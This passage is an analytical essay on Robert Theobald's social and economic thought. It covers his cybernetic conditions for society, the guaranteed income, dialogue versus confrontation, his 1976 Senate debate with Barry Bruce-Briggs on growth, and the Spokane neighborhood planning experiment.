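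Theobald defined responsibility as acting when one sees a gap between how things are and how they should be. In too many institutions, he said, anyone who asked for a change was told "I only work here". Cybernetics can explain why this is a fault, since a control system needs something that responds to the gap. But people still have to decide how things should be, just as someone has to choose the temperature on a thermostat.

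Along with the rule that no part should try to take over the whole, Theobald took from Bateson the idea that a parasite does badly in a host that suits it too well, because it multiplies until it kills the host and has nowhere to live. Theobald thought humanity was doing the same to its environment. This is good systems thinking as a warning about survival, but it does not show which parts of a society have too much power, or that every existing system deserves to survive.

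Finally, a system needs enough slack, or "play", to cope with the unexpected, and its parts have to be willing to adapt. Theobald said that in human terms this translates into "love". The need for slack is sound engineering, but it doesn't require love. Armies keep reserves and power companies keep spare generators for practical reasons, and people also adapt to one another for money or because the law requires it. Love is one reason to accommodate other people, and perhaps the best one, but Theobald brought it in from outside cybernetics.

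A dictatorship with an accurate secret police and officials who correct every deviation from the plan could also meet many of the conditions. They describe a society that works, so Theobald needed separate moral arguments to show that it should also be free.

### A public defender and a right to undistorted information

Three years earlier, Theobald had proposed institutions that would have put some of these conditions into practice. He pointed out that the government has all the resources in a criminal case and that a large corporation can hire many lawyers in a civil one. He wanted the government to pay public defenders, with the powers of officials, to take the side of individuals harmed by the government or large corporations. Their role would have been much broader than that of the usual public defender, who represents poor people accused of crimes. He cited a similar system in Scandinavia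 and said that Arthur Goldberg, then a Supreme Court justice, had proposed bringing it to the United States.

Someone who kept hearing "I only work here" could have taken the problem to a public defender, an official whose job was to pursue it. But Theobald let the defenders decide which cases deserved help, and did not say who would appoint them or what someone they turned away could do.

The right to undistorted information was more radical. Theobald wanted to penalize people who deliberately distort information for private gain, and he condemned advertisers who exploit people's weaknesses, propagandists who hide bad news and academics who distort the truth for reputation or power. One objection is that a government able to punish distortion could also punish its critics. He answered that the framers of the Constitution had meant free speech to produce free debate, not to protect deliberate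 deception, and that people must remain free to state the truth as they see it, however unpalatable. The guaranteed income would further protect people who did so.

Courts can sometimes draw this line. In March 1964 the Supreme Court ruled that a public official could win a libel suit over official conduct only if the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. But that rule applies to false statements that damage a particular person. Much of what Theobald condemned consists of selected true statements, and a court would have to decide which omissions were dishonest. He also accused the government of managing the news, so he was asking one of the main offenders to enforce his proposed rule. His proposal works better for product claims, because a buyer can test whether a television set does what the seller promised.

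### Dialogue and confrontation

Theobald wanted to change society through dialogue, in which people openly compare their views of reality instead of confronting one another. Dialogue requires trust, he explained, because people who describe their own reality also reveal themselves, and others can use that to hurt them. Confrontation destroys this trust, and he thought it would also fail to bring change. If Black activists or students disrupted the country until it had to choose between change and repression, he thought it would choose repression. In his view, the people in charge, mostly men between 45 and 65, already felt threatened by the young and spent most of their energy convincing themselves that things were fine, so frightening them would make them more rigid.

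All this rests on Theobald's belief that the establishment was "ill informed" rather than evil. If it were evil, he said, there would be no chance of peaceful change. He called President Johnson one of the worst-informed men in the country, because people who depend on a president for their living do not bring him bad news. About three years earlier, Theobald had met a powerful financier who had never heard the word "cybernation" and had no idea that riots were likely that summer.

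Information does sometimes change policy. Michael Harrington's book on American poverty, *The Other America* (1962), helped persuade the Kennedy administration to take up the issue. But in Theobald's own account of the war trap, Robert McNamara knew that missile defense was stupid and built it anyway. McNamara also told senators in August 1967 that more bombing of North Vietnam would not win the war, and the bombing continued. Early the next year, the commission Johnson had appointed to study the riots gave him a detailed report on segregation, unemployment and bad housing, and he did little with it. Officials can be well informed and mean no harm, and still do nothing because change would lose them money, votes or allies.

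Theobald had also viewed confrontation much more favorably in 1964. He wrote that the civil rights movement had "almost single-handed" pulled America out of apathy and forced it to face poverty, unemployment and poor education, using sit-ins, boycotts and marches as well as conversation. That July, Congress banned racial discrimination in hotels, restaurants and theaters, which gave Black Americans a large part of the right to buy from any seller that Theobald wanted. Martin Luther King Jr. had written from the Birmingham jail the year before that nonviolent protest creates enough tension to make people who have refused to negotiate start doing so. On this view, confrontation often leads to dialogue. Theobald's warning fits the riots better, since they helped Richard Nixon win in 1968 on a promise of law and order.

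### Who should plan

Theobald told the students that they had to invent a new society. He had already signed one proposal for doing so, from the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, which wanted planning agencies at local, regional and federal levels. The agencies would collect people's stated needs and gradually build a "national inventory of human requirements" for elected representatives to debate. They would also study the effects of introducing cybernation at different speeds, look for alternatives to military spending and help people move from jobs to other useful activities. The committee thought existing programs for depressed areas and displaced workers were too disconnected to amount to a plan, and it was encouraged by the record of planning in Europe.

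Elected representatives would make the final decisions, so this proposal is clearer than most about who decides. But the committee also told the agencies to find ways of encouraging cybernation. It had chosen that goal before anyone consulted the public, much as the highway planners had chosen a value for the redwoods. A town that wanted to keep its factory jobs could list them in the inventory, but the planners would already have instructions that worked against keeping them.

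The sociologist Daniel Bell chaired a very different effort, the Commission on the Year 2000, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences set up with money from the Carnegie Corporation. It first met in full in October 1965 and published its early papers and discussions in Daedalus' *Toward the Year 2000* (1967). Bell was appalled that Washington had "discovered" poverty and air pollution when people had anticipated both years before. He wanted experts to identify problems early enough for the country to have a choice of solutions. The members included economists, biologists, psychiatrists and government officials. The commission asked its authors to "think wild" if necessary. It aimed to describe alternative futures, and Bell did not believe anyone could reliably predict which would happen.

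Experts who describe alternative futures influence the choice among them, because people cannot choose a future the experts left out. When Bell asked the members whom they wanted to influence, he offered two possibilities, the "intellectual elite" and policy-makers. But he recognized the problem in his introduction to the Daedalus issue, where he wrote that centralized government created a need for new ways for citizens to take part in decisions, and that computer models raised questions about the place of technical experts in politics. He also expected more open conflict as the country made more of its choices through government and fewer through the market, and he thought political institutions would have to manage it. Theobald hoped that better understanding would reduce such conflict.

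Other futurists wanted the public itself to imagine the future. Arthur Waskow, a historian at the Institute for Policy Studies in Washington, took his model from the sit-ins. Black students who wanted integrated lunch counters sat down and ordered as if the counters were already integrated, and the owners had to respond. Waskow thought other groups could picture the society they wanted and start living part of it, changing the picture as they learned. This approach combines participation with confrontation, and Theobald would have had trouble accepting one without the other.

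Toffler, in *Future Shock*, offered the most detailed scheme. He noted that President Johnson had made federal agencies compare the costs and benefits of their programs, and asked who chose the programs' goals. Toffler separated probable futures, which scientists could estimate, from possible ones, which artists could help imagine, and preferable ones, which were a matter for politics. To decide what was preferable, he proposed "social future assemblies" in every city and neighborhood. Citizens would serve for a few days or weeks, as they do on juries, and technical staff would tell them what each goal would cost. According to Bezold's *Anticipatory Democracy and Aspirational Futures* (2010), Toffler later defined this "anticipatory democracy" as a way of combining public participation with awareness of the future. Bezold edited a 1978 book on early experiments with it.

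Toffler's case for participation was more pragmatic than Theobald's. He argued that in a closely connected society even a small group could disrupt everything by strikes or sabotage, so leaving people out had become dangerous. Those in power would have a reason to listen even if they felt no trust or love. But his assemblies could only advise elected officials, which was a serious weakness. Toffler wrote that President Eisenhower's commission on national goals had had no effect on policy, and an assembly of ordinary citizens could end the same way. He also admitted that fair representation could not be guaranteed.

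Theobald left more questions open than any of them. He did not say who should take part in a dialogue, how many people it could include or how its conclusions would become law. Some of his goals would require a vote. A constitutional right to an income would need the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and Congress would still have to set the amount and raise the taxes. He also had no procedure for settling disagreements between people who fully understand one another. A logger, a commuter and a conservationist could each learn how the others see the redwoods, but somebody would still have to decide where to put the road.

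## From economist to futurist: the later editions and their reception

Theobald kept the subtitle "essays and speeches" for the 1970 second edition, and the main text grew by only 13 pages, to 199. *An Alternative Future for America's Third Century* has 266 pages, and libraries catalog it as a first edition. Theobald also seems to have considered it a new book, since in June 1976 he listed it and *Beyond Despair* as his two latest. The catalog records for the later editions don't list the contents either, so there is no documentation of which essays he kept, dropped or added.

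The best clue is a warning against material growth that Stephen Silha remembered reading in 1970. If he remembered correctly, Theobald was attacking growth at least two years before *The Limits to Growth* (1972), the report to the Club of Rome that made growth a public controversy. The 1968 edition may have contained the same warning, because Theobald had described the consumption trap in 1967.

### A novel and an anthology

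Theobald's change of subject shows more clearly in *Teg's 1994*, a science fiction novel he wrote in these years with his wife, the anthropologist Jean M. Scott. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Theobald, Robert*, its heroine has won an Orwell Fellowship and discusses with others how the world got to 1994. In the novel, things are less bad than they might have been because people adopted alternative technologies. Theobald and Scott sent out mimeographed copies for comment in 1969, and the 1972 printed edition includes 60 pages of comments from readers and authors.

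This was futurism, the study of possible futures in order to choose among them, written as a story. A novel can help people imagine a future they might want, but it is not evidence that they could get there, because its technologies work as well as its authors want them to.

In 1973 Theobald and Stephanie Mills edited *The Failure of Success*, an anthology of 60 selections by writers as different as Lewis Carroll, the Ford Motor Company and members of the old Triple Revolution group. Kirkus Reviews summarized its message as saying that what people had taken for success was pollution, and that poor nations could not and should not industrialize. One contributor combined Theobald's old subject, employment, with his new one, the environment, arguing that Americans should use less energy per person and that society could never provide enough jobs for everyone who needed one.

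The reviewer hated it and, quoting Mills's claim that more people are "less free", asked whether she thought the thinly populated Europe of feudal times was freer. The question was fair, because crowding is only one of many things that limit freedom. The advice to poor nations has also aged badly. Industrial growth in China and other Asian countries later lifted hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty, though it also caused severe pollution.

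### Theobald's testimony to the Senate

On June 11, 1976, Theobald testified before a Senate panel on environmental science chaired by John Culver of Iowa. The other witness was Barry Bruce-Briggs of the Hudson Institute, a research organization that Herman Kahn co-founded. *Choosing Our Environment* (1976), published by the Senate Committee on Public Works, includes their statements and a long argument between them.

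Culver had asked about the quality of life, which Theobald defined as an opportunity for people to develop themselves to the fullest. He thought this required a culture of "enough" instead of a culture of more. He said that people need a certain amount for what they are doing, and that having more does as much damage as having less.

Theobald used cars to explain why the country could not just decide to stop growing once it had enough. The government wanted people to buy cars so that the economy would grow, to leave them parked to save energy, and to protect the air by fitting them with catalytic converters, which he said used more fuel. Separate committees of Congress worked on growth, ecology and energy, and each could do its job well while undoing the work of the others. He expected growth to take priority whenever these goals conflicted. As long as most adults needed a job to get an income,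 Congress had to promote growth to create jobs.

Theobald therefore proposed the guaranteed income and committed spending again, this time to make growth unnecessary. He added a tax reform that would end all deductions except necessary business ones and tax capital gains like other income. He did not deny that these measures might slow growth, but thought this would no longer matter to people who wanted only enough. He opposed the Humphrey-Hawkins bill, which would have guaranteed everyone a job, because he thought it would lead to more and more government control, much the same reason he had given in 1967.

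The car example is weaker than it looks. When most new American cars got catalytic converters in 1975, average mileage rose because engineers could tune the engines for efficiency again. Congress also passed mileage standards in December 1975, and ten years later new cars went over 50 percent farther on a gallon. Better technology can improve growth, clean air and energy savings together, even though nobody can maximize all three at once.

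His point about jobs is stronger. If output per hour of work rises by 2 percent a year and total output stays the same, employers need fewer hours of work every year. But a guaranteed income is not the only remedy. After ten years, the same number of people could produce the same output in a week of

40 ÷ 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 33 hours,

instead of 40, and could earn the same weekly pay. A shorter workweek would have let the country stop growing without separating income from jobs.

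### Bruce-Briggs's case for growth

Bruce-Briggs asked whose quality of life Theobald and the environmentalists were talking about. He traced the idea to the aristocrats and intellectuals who disliked the industrial revolution, and thought its modern supporters were mostly educated, prosperous people such as professors, teachers and journalists. In his view, factory workers, Black Americans and others still trying to move up wanted a higher standard of living. As evidence, he noted that only 9 percent of Sierra Club members had clerical or blue-collar jobs.

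His best example was Yellowstone. When it became a national park in 1872, he said, the train fare from Chicago cost a working man three months' wages, so only prosperous people went. By 1976 workers had campers and everyone had to wait in line to see Old Faithful. The change benefited workers at the expense of the families who used to have the park to themselves. He thought the same was true of highways and suburbs, and accused people already living in the suburbs of using environmental arguments to keep others out.

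When asked whether the current rate of growth was good for the country, he said it was too slow, and that faster growth would help pay for defense, social programs, foreign aid and pollution control. He pointed out that the most effective environmental measure in history had been keeping sewage out of drinking water. He believed North America had enough fuel for several hundred years, and that fusion, solar and geothermal power would become practically limitless in 30 or 40 years. But he expected Arab oil to remain the cheapest source of energy for a generation, so he thought the government would have to help develop the alternatives.

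Bruce-Briggs also defended the divided government that Theobald complained about. He said that the Department of Agriculture promoted tobacco while the surgeon general discouraged smoking because they were responding to different constituents, and that a government that made everything consistent would be a tyranny. Theobald answered that intelligence was not the same as fascism, and that agencies were already bullying people with contradictory demands. Both had a point. Congress can settle a contradiction by voting on it, without a tyranny or one plan for everything.

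The class argument explains why some people might oppose growth, but they could still be right about the damage. Culver's staff asked Bruce-Briggs in writing how he could call for a review of environmental standards when air pollution was getting worse. He replied that three of the six pollutants the law covered had fallen in Washington and the other three had hardly changed. Iowa had just had its first pollution alert, but the state had been measuring air quality for only two and a half years.

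Later evidence supports Bruce-Briggs on ordinary air pollution. Between 1970 and 2020, American emissions of six common pollutants fell by more than three-quarters while the economy more than tripled. But much of that decline was due to the kind of standards he suspected of limiting people's liberty. World emissions of carbon dioxide, however, have roughly doubled since he testified, and he had included a possible greenhouse effect in his list of dangers.

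Theobald replied that Bruce-Briggs had left out the middle position. Theobald did not want to return to a simple life, which he considered impossible, and thought the real problem was managing many connected dangers at once. One of these was that parents might learn a baby's sex early in pregnancy. Bruce-Briggs feared this would soon produce a surplus of boys in the United States, while Theobald mentioned India. Large surpluses of boys later appeared in India and China but not in the United States.

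They also disagreed about whether growth helps poor people. Theobald granted that growth had worked extremely well in the past, but said it was working less and less. He was largely right about the United States, where the official poverty rate was about 12 percent in 1976 and still close to 11 percent in 2024, even though output per person had more than doubled. The official rate leaves out food aid and tax credits, so it understates the progress. He was wrong about the world as a whole, as the Asian countries showed.

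### Abundance on a finite planet

In 1964 Theobald promised that machines could increase output almost without limit, but in 1976 he told the Senate that production could not keep growing in a finite world. The two claims are compatible if the first is about labor and the second about materials, since a factory that needs almost no workers still needs steel and fuel. In the 1964 essay he had already called for longer-lasting products to save raw materials, but his output forecasts did not allow for any shortages.

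The guaranteed income changed its purpose completely. In 1964 it was supposed to let poor people buy what idle factories could make, which would speed up growth. In 1976 it was supposed to free the country from having to grow. It also became harder to pay for. According to New Options' *We Can Redistribute Income Without Taxes—or Tears* (1986), the poorest fifth of American earners received 4 percent of all income in 1950 and again in 1980. Doubling their income would therefore take another 4 percent of the total. An economy growing by 4 percent a year could cover that from a single year's growth, and nobody else would have to lose anything. Without growth, everyone else would have to give up

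4 ÷ 96 = 4.2 percent

of their income. *New Options*, a political newsletter with Theobald on its board of advisors, thought plans like his had gone out of favor because Americans had come to fear higher taxes and deficits.

### Whether he left economics

The book collected essays and speeches, so it probably recorded Theobald's interests rather than turning him from an economist into a futurist. The Ripon Society's magazine was already calling him a futurist in March 1969, but it did so because he predicted that jobs would become scarce, an idea central to his economics. Culver introduced him in 1976 as the father of the guaranteed income. His late book *Reworking Success*, as quoted in The Seattle Times' *Robert Theobald, 70, Futurist And Author*, still warned that technology "will deprive many people of the possibility of earning a living". All this fits Silha's report that he preferred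 to be called a radical economist.

Theobald's way of arguing did change. The 1964 essay is full of figures on output, unemployment and poverty, while the 1976 statement has almost none. In it he repeated his conditions for a working society, to which he had added a respect for mystery, but did not specify how much the guaranteed income should be, what it would cost or how far production should fall. An economist would have had to supply those numbers before testing his later proposals.

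Theobald said he turned to the public because of an earlier appearance before Congress, where someone told him that the guaranteed income was a great idea but not politically feasible. He concluded that Congress votes for what people are willing to do, so anyone who wanted a new policy had to change citizens' opinions first, preferably in their hometowns.

### Drafts, networks and potholes

Theobald worked the way he recommended to others. According to The Christian Science Monitor, he published most of his books in preliminary copies with room for readers to challenge him and write down their own ideas. He never had a secretary, because he wanted people to find new ways of working together, and he tried to answer every call or letter within three days. He stayed out of universities to avoid what he saw as the traps of bureaucracy. This gave him freedom but also meant that no colleagues or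 students had a regular duty to check his forecasts.

At the hearing, Theobald described a new kind of document, the "problem/possibility focuser". For a subject such as food or energy, it would set out what people agreed on, what they disagreed on and which questions they still needed to consider. This is a useful alternative to a report that argues for one side. But someone still has to decide which disagreements to include, and giving every view equal space can make a weak one look credible.

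Theobald had also become more specific about who should make decisions. He rejected instant electronic referendums because people cannot give good answers to questions they do not understand. He wanted the most competent people available to form a group for each problem, keep looking for new members and step aside for younger ones. He did not say who would judge their competence. Robert Stilger, who worked with him at the Northwest Regional Foundation in Spokane, Washington, warned that citizen participation often just replaces one elite with another.

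The foundation's work in Spokane tested participation in practice. In 1975 the city hired it to help residents decide how to use a federal grant. Volunteers knocked on doors, and more than 350 people came to a public hearing in a room built for 125. Two neighborhoods of about 200 blocks each then planned how to spend $140,000, which was at most $700 a block. They put just over half into paving streets and alleys, and some residents whose alleys were already paved agreed to let others go first. Stilger reported that the city council approved the plan.

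That is good evidence that neighbors can settle a practical question by talking, but it is little evidence that a country could divide its national income that way, because the sums are far larger and the people involved never meet. The account also comes from the foundation, whose program director, Susan Virnig, ran the project. Theobald was the foundation's main consultant, but his part in the neighborhood meetings is unclear. Some residents never accepted the process and distrusted federal money so much that they collected enough signatures to force a vote on refusing it.

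### The book's readers

Silha said he was never the same after reading *An Alternative Future for America*, and he later worked with Theobald. This is the clearest account of the book changing someone's life, but it is one friend's tribute. Stilger, who called Theobald one of the century's most influential futurists, was also a friend and colleague. Swallow Press published three versions of the book, which suggests steady interest, but it is impossible to say how much without sales figures.

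There is no clear evidence that the book influenced futures education, which teaches people to think about possible futures. Theobald did a great deal of teaching outside universities, and before the hearing he had spent 15 months working intensively with community colleges. When he polled his lecture audiences in the months before the hearing, never more than 5 percent thought schools were preparing people for the world they would live in. But people who go to hear a critic of the schools are likely to agree with him already, and the polls do not show how many had read his book.
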